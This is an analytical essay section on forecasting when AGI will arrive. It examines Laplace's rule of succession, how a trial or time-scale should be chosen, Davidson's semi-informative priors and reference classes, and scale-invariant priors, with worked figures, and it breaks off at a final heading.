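Before choosing a time-scale, a forecaster has to decide whether time is the right thing to count. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of a new operation that surgeons have performed once, successfully. Each operation is a trial with its own patient and outcome, so Laplace's rule gives the next patient a 2/3 chance of survival. If the operation took four hours, it would be a mistake to count it as 240 one-minute successes, because the minutes are different stages of one procedure, not repetitions of the same trial. Counting them that way would lower the next patient's chance to 241/481, just over 1/2. Time between operations doesn't count either, so if nobody performs the operation for a year, the record stays at one success in one trial. The same reasoning applies to rocket launches and elections.

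An earthquake can come at any moment, so every hour without one is evidence, and the amount of evidence depends on how long someone has been watching. Once the forecaster has fixed the prior median wait, she can record that time in days or decades with no real difference to the forecast.

AGI is hard to classify. It could arrive on any date, which suggests counting time, but it won't arrive unless people work on it. Even when Davidson counts calendar years, he wouldn't count a year without any AI research as a trial. But research doesn't come in separate attempts, as launches do. A training run, in which a developer fits an AI system to data, has a beginning and an end, but much of the work that might lead to AGI happens between runs. Davidson therefore tries three measures of opportunity: years, researchers' work, and computing power.

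### Counting an event once

In July 2022 Sevilla suggested asking the philosopher Alan Hájek how a forecaster should deal with an inconsistency in Laplace's rule. The rule gives one result if there has been one year of global pandemic in the last 20, and another if there have been 12 months of pandemic in the last 240. Sevilla posted the question in *What should I ask Alan Hájek, philosopher of probability*, a forum thread collecting questions for a podcast interview.

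One success in 20 years gives a 2/22 chance, about 9%, that next year is a pandemic year. Twelve successes in 240 months, chained over the next 12 months, give a 48% chance of at least one pandemic month. With 20 years on record, a change of step alone could not produce so large a gap. The monthly count also turns one pandemic into 12 successes, as if a new one had broken out each month. It assumes that the months are exchangeable, so that 12 pandemic months in a row are as likely as the same 12 scattered over two decades. In reality, a pandemic under way this month will probably still be under way next month.

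Counting onsets removes most of the disagreement. There was one onset with either time step, and the chance of another next year is 9.1% with yearly trials and 9.3% with monthly ones. A more careful monthly count would leave out the 11 months after the onset, assuming a second pandemic can't begin during the first. That leaves 229 months and raises the chance to 9.7%.

Someone planning hospital capacity may care less about when pandemics start than about whether one will be under way in a particular month. She needs to estimate how often pandemics start and how long they last, and for the near future she also needs to know whether one is under way now. Forecasts of AGI avoid this complication because they are only about when it first arrives.

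The opposite error is to use a step so long that several events fall within it. A success means that at least one event happened during the step, so two earthquakes in the same step count as one. The Chilean record has 14 large earthquakes between 1906 and 2022. If the whole period is a single trial, it is one success out of one, and the rule gives a 2/3 chance of another large earthquake in the next 116 years. With yearly trials, the chance is above 99.99%. Forecasters can avoid this error by using steps short enough that two events rarely share one, or by counting the events and dividing by the time. The problem doesn't arise for an event that has never happened, because there are no occurrences to merge.

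### Finer steps and different quantities

Switching from years to months is trivial in Davidson's sense, because at the end of 2026 the record is seven times as long as the horizon in either unit. Counting researcher-years (one person's work for one year) instead changes the ratio, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956.

When Davidson kept Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 and varied only the definition of a trial, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%. The 71% came from treating each researcher-year as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, that figure implies about two and a half times as much research in those 16 years as in the previous 64. Davidson did not trust these forecasts, which share the rule's optimism about early trials, but they show that the definition of a trial matters much more than the choice between years and seconds.

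A forecaster who changes the quantity being counted makes a claim about what causes success. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubled tomorrow. Someone who counts researcher-years would expect about twice as many chances of AGI next year, while someone who counts calendar years would not change her forecast. They disagree about how research works. The history of other technologies could help settle that disagreement, but no such evidence could tell us whether to count in years or months.

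### Why Davidson counts percentage increases

Davidson rejects the plain count of researcher-years that produced the 71%. If the cumulative amount of research grows by 11% a year, then after a long record of failure the rule gives the next year a chance of about 0.11/1.11, or 10%. That chance stays the same whether the failures have lasted a hundred years or a thousand. Davidson finds this unreasonable, which seems right.

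His preferred trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He derives it from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of later research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and if it is negative, they make new ones harder. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time gives

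A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ)δR,

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. A is therefore proportional to R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ), and every 1% increase in R raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2, and 1% more research improves the technology by 2.01%.

The derivation works only if φ is below 1. Davidson's evidence for this is that the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1, the rate of improvement would have risen in step with the number of researchers.

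Davidson also has to assume that each 1% improvement in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This is the weaker part of the argument because it rests on judgment, namely his impression that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress. He also wants the prior to allow for uncertainty about the order of magnitude of the effort required. If a forecaster doesn't know whether AGI needs a hundred thousand researcher-years or a hundred million, it makes sense to treat each doubling of effort alike. Counting each researcher-year as a trial would instead give the latest doubling as many trials as all the earlier work combined.

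The size of the percentage matters as little as the choice between years and months. A doubling contains about 70 successive increases of 1%, or about seven of 10%. Whichever the forecaster chooses, the number of trials in any period is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, so the ratio of future trials to past ones stays the same.

On Davidson's assumptions, the most computing power used to develop a single AI system grew by a factor of about 10^17.7 between 1956 and 2020, or roughly 59 doublings. In a middle case, it would double another 14 times by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gives a 19.4% chance of AGI in that time if each doubling counts as a trial, and 19.7% if each increase of 10% or 1% does. Davidson's rule of thumb is that the choice of increase makes little difference if more than five trials are on record and more than five are still to come.

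Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of Davidson's work, points out that even with few trials on record, a forecaster can keep her predictions the same by changing the first-trial probability along with the percentage increase in inputs that counts as a trial. Davidson's own calculations use increases of 0.01%, so the step size has no visible effect.

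If each 1% increase in total research effort counts as a trial, then once the number of researchers stops growing, each trial takes longer than the last. After 10,000 years of steady work, the next trial takes a century. In Davidson's example, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then levels off. With these percentage trials, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after 10,000 years of effort is 51%. With calendar years as trials and the same initial view of AGI's difficulty, it is 3%.

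### Davidson's 2021 results

Davidson replaced Laplace's first-trial probability with much lower values based on comparable projects. These were his estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020:

| What is counted | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, in percentage increases | 2% | 8% | 15% |
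| Computing power, in percentage increases | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The central estimates are 11 percentage points apart, compared with 57 under Laplace's rule. The relative improvement is smaller, with the highest estimate nearly four times the lowest, down from five times. Some of the narrowing comes from dropping the plain count of researcher-years.

The figures come from the formula t/(T + t + τ), where T is the length of the record, t is the horizon and τ is the prior median wait. The formula works for any quantity, provided all three are in the same unit. Davidson's central first-trial probability for a calendar year is 1/300, which makes τ 299 years. With 64 years on record and a 16-year horizon, the chance of AGI is 16/379, or 4.2%.

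To count researchers, he took 4.3% a year as the growth rate of a typical research field, which was the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. If AI had grown at that rate, he reasoned, counting researchers should give the same forecast as counting years. His estimate for AI was 11%, based mainly on the number of peer-reviewed papers, though other sources suggested figures from 3% to 21%. At 11%, each calendar year counts as about 2.5 years of typical growth. The record becomes 159 typical years and the horizon 40, while τ stays at 299, so the chance rises to about 8%.

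When the growth rate is two and a half times the typical one, the forecast only doubles, because faster growth adds to past failures as well as future opportunities. The forecast also depends heavily on which growth rate is taken as typical. When Davidson used 8.6%, the high end of the range for the individual fields he had data on, the forecast fell to 5.1%.

Defining trials by computing power required more assumptions. Davidson counted a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone had used to develop an AI system. He would have preferred to use the whole field's total, but that is harder to measure. He started the count with the computing power one dollar would buy in 1956 and ended it with GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that held the record in 2020. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. The starting amount serves the same purpose as a start date, but the forecast is not very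 sensitive to it. Beginning with $100 instead of $1 would add only about two percentage points to the forecast.

Davidson then needed a way to convert between research and computing power. An OpenAI study had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. At 11% annual growth, total AI research would have doubled once over the same period. He therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. This makes τ about 27 factors of ten, compared with nearly 18 on record.

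He assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold by 2036. The chance of AGI by then would be 6.9% if the largest training run cost $100 million, and about 12% if it cost $100 billion. The average of the two is 9.5%, not much above the figure for researcher-years.

Davidson got the 15% in the table by averaging this count of computing power with three methods based on biological estimates, such as the computation performed by a human brain, or by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Two of the three start counting only once a training run uses as much computation as a brain performs in about two weeks. GPT-3 used only 300 times that much, so these two methods had very few failures to count. Epoch AI lists a 1956 start for all three rows of the table, which is misleading for the last one. Much of the rise from 8% to 15% comes from a later start date and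 different views about how much computation AGI needs.

### Replacing the 2021 inputs

The table shows what Davidson thought reasonable in 2021, not a current estimate. If 2026 ends without AGI, six of the 16 years will have passed. With his central inputs otherwise unchanged, the chance of AGI in the next 10 years is then 2.6% by calendar years and 5.0% by researcher-years. By computing power it is 5.5%, assuming the same 1956 start and a largest training run that grows steadily to a cost of $1 billion in 2036. In a similar calculation, Davidson's overall central estimate, which combined all three counts, fell from 8.0% to 4.6% when he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

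The growth rates need replacing too. The path to a $1 billion run implies that the computing power of the largest run grows about 1.9-fold a year. That was cautious at the time, because spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If spending had kept rising tenfold every two years after GPT-3, it would have passed $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2025, and it would reach $100 billion in 2029. Davidson's most aggressive figure for 2036 is also $100 billion.

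Faster growth in computing power than he assumed raises the forecast only if it continues. Suppose computing power gained twice as many factors of ten each year from 2021 to 2026 as his $1 billion path implies, and growth then returned to that path. The chance of AGI in the following 10 years would be 5.3%, slightly lower than the original 5.5%, because the extra computing power has already been used without producing AGI. If the faster growth lasted until 2036, the chance would be 10.1%. The latest figures for computing power therefore matter mainly as a guide to growth over the next decade.

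The same applies to researchers. If the field had always grown at a constant rate, counting from 1956 could never give more than a 12.5% chance of AGI in the 10 years after 2026, however high the rate. Laplace's rule approaches the same limit as the step shrinks to zero, because in both cases the 70 years of failure outweigh the prior. To get a higher figure from research effort, the forecaster has to either expect growth to speed up or start counting later than 1956.

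## Setting the time-scale from comparable cases

Laplace's rule sets the prior median wait, τ, equal to one step, whatever the forecaster counts as a step. Davidson lets her use any step, but she must then choose a first-trial probability to suit it. She should base that probability on how long comparable projects have taken.

### Choosing the step and the first-trial probability together

Davidson keeps the one virtual success of Laplace's rule and adds more virtual failures. With M virtual trials in all, one of them a success, the first-trial probability is 1/M. After N real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

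1/(M + N).

Setting M to 2 gives Laplace's rule. For any other M the trials chain together as before, and the chance of at least one success in the next n trials is n/(M − 1 + N + n). Multiplying top and bottom by the step Δ gives

t/(τ + T + t), where τ = (M − 1)Δ.

The formula itself is familiar, but it now shows which first-trial probability produces the τ she wants.

If the chance of AGI in the first calendar year is 1/300, Davidson's central figure, then after 70 years without AGI, the chance of it in the next 10 years is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%.

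To redo this in months, the forecaster keeps τ at 299 years, or 3,588 months, so the chance of AGI in the first month is 1/3,589. With a record of 840 months and a horizon of 120, the forecast is 120/4,548, which equals 10/379, or 2.6%. In seconds, τ is about 9.4 billion, so the chance in the first second is about 1 in 9.4 billion. With 2.2 billion seconds without AGI on record and 316 million to come, the forecast is again 2.6%. All three versions also give AGI a 3.2% chance in the first ten years, whereas Laplace's rule gave 91% with yearly steps and nearly 100% with one-second steps.

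The yearly and monthly versions agree about everything else as well, because they express the same belief. Under the yearly prior, the chance that a year passes without AGI has a Beta(299, 1) distribution. The chance that a month passes without AGI is the twelfth root of the yearly chance, so it has a Beta(3588, 1) distribution, which is the monthly forecaster's prior.

Dividing 1/300 by 12 gives the first month a probability of 1/3,600, which makes τ 11 months too long but changes the forecast only from 2.64% to 2.63%. A formula in a later post by Davidson contains a similar approximation. It gives next year's chance as 1/(N + M + 2), where 1/M is meant to be the chance for the first year, but when N is zero the formula gives 1/(M + 2). The difference hardly matters when M is 300, but when M is 2 it turns a first-trial probability of 1/2 into 1/4. Removing the 2 from the denominator corrects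 the formula.

None of this helps a forecaster who settles on 1/300 without saying what period it covers. If she gives 1/300 to the first month, τ is only about 25 years and the forecast for the next decade rises to 9.5%. Davidson avoids this by fixing the chance over a stated period. One of his examples gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of effort. Setting 20/(20 + τ) equal to 1/10 gives a τ of 180 years, so the chance is 1/181 for the first year or 1/2,161 for the first month. With yearly or monthly steps, the forecast for the next decade after 70 failed years is 3.8%.

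In general, if the event has a chance q of happening in the first Y years,

τ = Y(1 − q)/q.

### What comparable projects suggest

The last formula gives a time-scale for AGI, τ, from the share of comparable projects that succeed within a given time. If a quarter of hard computer-science problems are solved within 20 years, a number Davidson invented for illustration, then τ is 60 years and the first-trial probability is 1/61. He recommends repeating this for several groups of comparable cases, known as reference classes (he used four), and weighting each result by how much the class resembles AGI.

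Davidson thinks the most relevant class is ambitious but feasible technologies that an established research field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. His conservative estimate of the chance of achieving AGI in the first year of effort is 1/300, which implies a 25% chance within a century. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, which implies even odds within about 50 years. He also sets a floor of 1/3,000, because he thinks it unreasonable to give a serious field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in 100 years.

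A list of successes leaves out the projects that failed, and Davidson says he tried to correct for that in the conservative estimate. The optimistic estimate is harder to defend because it makes the median wait shorter than the 75 years his successful projects took. Setting τ to 75 years would give a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 6.5% chance of AGI in the next decade, and that still doesn't account for failed projects.

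The next class, technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020, provides a check on the method. Reasoning that gives AGI a decent chance should do the same for other ambitious projects, and the total number expected to succeed should be plausible. A commenter on Davidson's forum summary suggested adding mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality, and Davidson agreed that the framework could cover other technologies. He supposes that ten transformative technologies are under way and expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in ten years, which gives an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the limit is 1/300.

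These limits are looser than the formula gives for brand-new projects. If an average of half a technology out of ten succeeds, each has a 5% chance, so τ would have to exceed 190 years and the first-trial probability would be below 1/191. A limit of 1/100 is right if the ten projects have already gone about 91 years without success, and the same age would also justify the 1/300 limit. Davidson has very little confidence in the precise numbers, and they clearly depend on how old the projects are.

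Another set of comparable cases is the few technological developments that transformed work and society. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind, so the frequency of such developments limits the first-trial probability. Davidson assumes that there have been two and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives an upper limit of 1/130. This quantifies the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. But a frequency estimated from two events is very uncertain, and he concedes that perhaps no past development had an impact comparable to AGI's.

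His last class is notable mathematical conjectures. He cites a finding by AI Impacts, a research group, that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. He considers these data the best of the four classes but the least relevant, since proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. His use of the figure also differs slightly from the finding. If every conjecture had a constant 1/170 chance each year, half would be solved within about 117 years. He uses 1/170 as a first-trial probability, which implies a median wait of 169 years because the rule lowers the chance after every failure.

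Davidson combined the four classes by judgment. He favors a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, preferring the higher end, and his best figure is 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction, or more. A factor of three around 1/300 gives 1/900 to 1/100, which is nearly the whole range. None of the four classes produces 1/1,000 directly. It lies between the floor and the conservative estimate from the first class, so the low end rests on less evidence than the high end.

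Other reference classes might have given a different τ. Reviewers suggested hard business problems, the time from a technology's inception to its realization, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. People have reached the moon, but most of these ambitions remain unfulfilled after thousands of years, so this last class would suggest a much longer τ than a list of successful research programs.

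### From a first-trial probability to a forecast

The table shows what each first-trial probability implies. Davidson calculated the forecasts for 2021 to 2036, assuming 64 failed years. The last column applies the same formula to the running example.

| Chance in the first year | Prior median wait | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failed years | Chance in 2027–2036, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|
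| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/200 | 199 years | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/500 | 499 years | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.93% |
| 1/2,000 | 1,999 years | 0.77% | 0.48% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.52% | 0.32% |

Before rounding, every figure in the last column is 10/16 of the one to its left. The record and horizon add up to 80 years in both cases, so the denominator is the same and only the number of years left differs.

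Davidson's preferred range gives forecasts from 0.93% to 5.6% for the next 10 years, a sixfold spread. Under Laplace's rule, switching from years to seconds moved the forecast by about 0.15 percentage points, so after 70 years the choice of time-scale affects the forecast far more than the choice of unit.

Doubling the first-trial probability nearly doubles the forecast near the bottom of the table but raises it much less near the top, because a forecaster who expected AGI sooner has to correct more when it doesn't arrive. Davidson illustrates this with a traveler who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she first thought rain had a 1/2 chance each day, she now gives it 1/12. If she started at 1/50, she has only dropped to 1/60. The ten dry days add ten days to her median wait for rain in both cases, but the wait rises from 1 day to 11 in the first and from 49 to 59 in the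 second.

A forecaster who started at 1/300 and ignored the record of failure would put the chance of AGI in the next decade at 3.2%. Counting the 70 failures lowers that to 2.6%. For someone who started at 1/1,000, counting them lowers the chance from 0.99% to 0.93%. A forecast near 1% therefore has to come mainly from an initial belief that the project was likely to take many centuries, rather than from the fact that people have been trying and failing since 1956.

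The start date also matters less when τ is long. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast from 7.8% to 11.8% if the first year is given a probability of 1/50, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% if it is given 1/300. Davidson also tries starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. Because technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress; counting all years equally would nearly rule out AGI soon. With these weights, the period before 1956 amounts to between 139 and 220 modern years, and a first-year probability of 1/300 gives a forecast of 1.7% to 1.9% for the next decade.

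*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, values Davidson's approach mainly as a check on more detailed models. Those models may share the same errors, while his probabilities draw more broadly on the history of technology. That use seems fair, but the review also places his central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of the century, which is much too early. His central inputs, which combine calendar years with research effort and computing power, give a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, and his high-end inputs give 35%, so both put the 50% point after 2100. If only calendar years are counted, with a probability of 1/300 for the first year, the 50% point is 369 years after the end of 2026.

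A misprint in Epoch AI's summary could mislead readers in the same direction. The summary gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is his forecast for 2036 when counting calendar years. Using 4% in the formula as the chance for the first year would give 9.6% for the next decade instead of 2.6%.

### How quickly failures should lower the chance

So far there has been one virtual success. Davidson lets this number vary too, to control how fast the forecaster gives up her initial view. With v virtual successes, the chance for the next trial after N failures is

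1/(M + N/v).

At v = 1, each failure adds 1 to the denominator. At v = 0.5 it adds 2, and at v = 10 it adds only 0.1. The number of virtual successes, v, can be any positive number, including a fraction, because it is the first parameter of the beta distribution that describes the forecaster's opinion of p. The second parameter is v(M − 1). A larger v concentrates that opinion around the first-trial probability, so it takes more failures to shift it.

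The forecaster should choose v according to how well she thinks she knows the project's difficulty. If AGI closely resembled one class of projects that had all proved about equally hard, she could be confident and use a large v. If it loosely resembles several classes that differ from each other, she should use a small one. Davidson credits this link to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of his academic reviewers.

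The second column below shows his test for a sensible value, which is what a 1/100 chance per year becomes after a century of failure. The other columns show the results of applying each value to the running example.

| Virtual successes | 1/100 a year becomes, after 100 failures | Next 10 years, starting from 1/100 | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1,100 | 1.2% | 0.95% | 0.57% |
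| 0.5 | 1/300 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.87% |
| 1 | 1/200 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.93% |
| 2 | 1/150 | 7.1% | 2.9% | 0.96% |
| 10 | 1/110 | 8.9% | 3.2% | 0.99% |

Davidson rejects v = 0.1 because it overreacts to failure. Someone who thought AGI had a 1/100 chance each year would not find 50 years of failure very surprising, yet with this value those years would cut her estimate to 1/600. Such a large cut would make sense only if she had known that AGI would be either very easy or very hard. He rejects v = 10 because it underreacts. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a century of failure would have a probability of only 37%, so it should lower the estimate further than the 1/110 that this value gives. He finds the update most reasonable at v = 1, with 0.5 next, and would be surprised if many people wanted a value far outside the range from 0.5 to 2.

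He gives two more reasons for keeping v at or below 1. He thinks p is more likely to lie between 0 and 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, and the prior has that shape only if v is at most 1. When v is exactly 1, the median wait is M − 1 trials, which makes the first-trial probability easier to interpret. Epoch AI summarizes the case for 1 similarly, as a mixture of pragmatism, a plausible prior and a plausible size of update.

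These are weak reasons for picking a number. Davidson himself says that the shape of the prior doesn't persuade him much and that convenience could at most break a tie. His better defense is that, with a starting value of 1/300, choosing between 0.5 and 1 changes the forecast for the next decade by less than half a percentage point.

Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the forecast more when the first-trial probability is 1/100, from 5.6% to 3.9%. Part of that drop is artificial, because a forecaster who assigns AGI roughly even odds of arriving within the first century would use 1/100 with one virtual success but something closer to 1/50 with half of one. Making both changes lowers the forecast only to 4.9%.

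The defense weakens over longer periods. Davidson finds that with a first-trial probability of 1/100, halving the number of virtual successes lowers the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2100 from 33% to 23%. With 1/300, halving raises the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years from 3% to 12%. Halving also changes the familiar rule that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. For half a virtual success, Davidson gives another 2Y years. That figure is the inverse of next year's chance, but the median further wait is longer and approaches 3Y once Y is much longer than the prior wait.

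One virtual success also has an advantage when the forecaster changes the time step, because a beta prior for the yearly chance converts into an exact beta prior for the monthly chance only when v is 1. With any other value, the yearly and monthly versions differ slightly even after she adjusts the first-trial probability. For waits as long as these, rounding the forecast removes the difference.

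Davidson could instead have fixed the total number of virtual trials, M × v, but he decided against this because the first-trial probability would then have two roles. With 20 virtual trials, 20 failures lower a starting chance of 1/2 to 1/4 and a starting chance of 1/500 to 1/1,000. The second drop seems too large, because someone who started at 1/500 should expect 20 failures in a row. Fixing the virtual successes at 10 still gives 1/4 in the first case but gives a much more sensible 1/502 in the second.

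### Disputes over the starting point

Sempere, commenting on Davidson's forum summary, suspected that the method counts the failures twice. Davidson lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is a "highly ambitious" technology, and then lowers the forecast again for each year without AGI. But Sempere argued that we know AGI is highly ambitious because 65 years of work haven't produced it.

Davidson replied that the description would have been appropriate in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labor. He had also struggled to find any reference class that supported a first-trial probability above 1/50. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, in which case the range was too conservative.

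Sempere's objection would have its largest effect if Davidson's figures already reflected every failure up to the end of 2020. A figure of 1/300 would then be equivalent to starting at 1/236 and seeing 64 failures, leaving only the six years since 2020 to count. Starting from 1/300, the forecast for the next decade would be 3.2% instead of 2.6%. Starting from 1/1,000, it would barely change, but from 1/100 it would rise from 5.6% to 8.7%. The objection therefore matters mainly at the top of the range.

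Hindsight can also raise the first-trial probability. Davidson acknowledges that in 1956, AI might have looked like a small branch of computer science that could turn out to be a fad. Treating it as a serious research field from the start uses knowledge that came later. Relying on recent experts' opinion that AGI is feasible has the same effect.

Nobody could have built AGI within a year of the Dartmouth workshop, let alone within a second, so a chance of 1/300 for the first year or 1 in 9.4 billion for the first second doesn't seem to describe anything that could have happened. Davidson accepts that the early probabilities are too high and says that AGI would never have arrived in the first three years. One fix he offers is to start the count later. If AI had no chance of success before 1966, starting then changes the forecast for the next decade from 2.6% to 2.7%. He admits that this is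 crude, since the chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966.

Davidson's more general answer is to treat the trials as a device for spreading probability over the total time AGI might take. The chance for the first year then only sets the curve's starting height. A forecaster who can't make sense of that number can choose the chance of success within a century, or the median wait, and calculate the first-year chance from that. Davidson grants that a continuous version would be cleaner in theory, but he keeps the trials because they are easier to explain. With one virtual success, the formula gives the same answer however finely the forecaster divides the time, so keeping the trials doesn't change the forecast.

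Another worry is that the method would give substantial odds to absurd events. Davidson replies that events like the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone would get much lower first-trial probabilities, because no serious research field is working on them. The alchemists' long record of failure would further lower the odds of finding the philosopher's stone.

The reference classes are less useful for distinguishing similar goals. Davidson doubts that his judgments about which projects are comparable would change enough to reflect a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI. He expects them to reflect larger changes, since a grandmaster-strength chess program, for example, doesn't belong among the technologies that transformed society. But a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between forecasts for two versions of AGI would be meaningless.

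Davidson argues against Laplace's rule by imagining someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for one more. The guess is poor because most buildings last far longer. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* questions this objection. It agrees that the person should use what she knows about other buildings. But it argues that if she had never seen a building before, her guess would be reasonable even though it was wrong, because every other method would also get it wrong with so little data.

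For buildings, this doesn't really disagree with Davidson. The difference matters for AGI only if AGI is unlike anything anyone has tried before, and a reader who finds all four of his reference classes irrelevant might well think that it is. Even then, she couldn't use her ignorance to choose the time step for Laplace's rule.

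## Rules that contain no time unit

A forecaster who rejects every comparable case has no basis for choosing τ, the prior median wait. She might still want a forecast that doesn't depend on whether she counts in years or seconds. Sevilla and Erdil derive such a forecast from the 1/λ prior, the only prior that keeps its form when the unit of time changes.

### Deriving the 1/λ prior

Suppose the forecaster has a prior density f for the rate λ, in events per year, and a colleague measures rates per month. A monthly rate of λ is a yearly rate of 12λ, so her density becomes 12f(12λ) in his units. The first 12 is there because the range of possible rates is now a twelfth as wide, so the density has to be 12 times as high. If neither of them knows anything about the time-scale, this should be the density he would have chosen himself, f(λ). For any other pair of units the 12 becomes some other number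 c, and the condition is

c × f(cλ) = f(λ).

Setting λ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the density must be proportional to 1/λ.

Jaynes reached the same answer by imagining two people who observe one process with watches that run at different speeds.

The 1/λ prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten. A rate between one event per 1,000 years and one per 100 gets as much weight as a rate between one per 100 years and one per 10. The factors of ten never run out in either direction, so the total weight is infinite, but Bayes' theorem can still produce a usable posterior from it. If S events have happened in a time T, the probability of that record is proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT). Multiplying by 1/λ gives a posterior proportional to λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT), and averaging e^(−λt) over that posterior gives

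P(no event in the next t) = (1 + t/T)^(−S).

This is the time-invariant rule. T and t appear only as a ratio, so the unit cancels. After two events in 20 years, the chance of no events in the next 10 years is 1.5^(−2), or 44%. Measuring the same periods as 240 months and 120 months also gives 44%.

### Why it fails before the first event

When S = 0, as for AGI, the exponent is zero and the chance of no event is 1 over any horizon. The rule gives AGI zero probability because the record can't offset the infinite weight that the rule puts on very low rates. Seventy years of failure are strong evidence against a rate of one per year, but almost none against one per million years.

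*Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, which covers searches for bursts of gravitational waves, encounters the same problem and notes that a finite answer requires a lowest allowed rate. But a lowest rate introduces a time-scale, and the forecast depends on the one chosen. For AGI in the 10 years after 2026, a minimum of one event per 1,000 years gives a 5.8% chance, one per 10,000 years gives 3.0%, and one per million years gives 1.5%.

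Jaynes found that his prior for yes-or-no trials, which is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), breaks down in the same way. Once there has been at least one success and one failure, the chance of success on the next trial is the fraction of successes so far. But if every trial has failed, all the weight goes to p = 0. He thought people do sometimes reason this way. For example, a chemist who sees one small sample of an unlabeled compound dissolve in water concludes at once that all of it will dissolve.

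On his reading, the virtual success and virtual failure in Laplace's rule represent the knowledge that both outcomes are possible. A forecaster who adds a virtual success for AGI therefore assumes that AGI is possible, which most such forecasters would grant. But the virtual success also counts as much as a real arrival of AGI would, and assuming only that AGI is possible doesn't justify any particular weight.

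### Two repairs with the same prior

Sevilla and Erdil offer two ways to get a forecast when S is 0. The first, which they credit to Eric Neyman, is to apply Laplace's rule with ever shorter steps. If the record is one unit of time, divided into N steps, the chance of no event during a further time t is

(N + 1)/(N(1 + t) + 1),

which approaches 1/(1 + t) as N grows. For a record of any length T, the limit is T/(T + t). (Their appendix prints a 2 where the last 1 belongs. With the 2, the chance of no event during a period of zero length would be (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1. The error disappears as N grows, so the limit is correct.)

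For AGI by the end of 2036 this gives 12.5%, the figure that counting in seconds had already reached to within rounding.

Sevilla and Erdil's second repair is a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. They keep only the programs that output k zeros and then ones forever, where each zero is a failure. Writing k in binary takes about log₂k digits, and a standard code needs about as many more to show where the number ends. Each extra digit halves a program's weight, so the weight is about 1/k². The weights for all k from n onward add up to roughly 1/n. After N zeros, the chance of at least fN more is therefore N/((1 + f)N), or 1/(1 + f). Substituting t/T for f gives T/(T + t) again.

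Sevilla and Erdil are happier to recommend the formula because two derivations lead to it. The derivations are less independent than they look. As the step shrinks, the exponential prior behind Laplace's rule flattens until every rate has the same density. With a flat density for λ, the density of the waiting time x is

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λx) dλ = 1/x²,

which is the weight that the second repair gives to k. Both start from the same prior, written once for the rate and once for the date.

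The 1/k² weighting also depends on the code. More compact codes exist, and one gives weights of roughly 1/(k(log k)²). With those weights, the chance of AGI in the next 10 years is about 3% if each zero stands for a year and about 0.6% if it stands for a second. The second repair gives the same forecast in any unit only because the first code uses more digits than it needs.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) also uses a flat prior on the rate, but with a maximum. The chance of survival approaches the same form once the record is long compared with the shortest average wait that the maximum allows. For AGI, the forecast is 12.5% if the maximum is one event per year and 4.3% if it is one per century. So the 12.5% forecast fits someone who thought in 1956 that AGI might well be much easier than a century-long project.

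### Jeffreys' prior and half a virtual success

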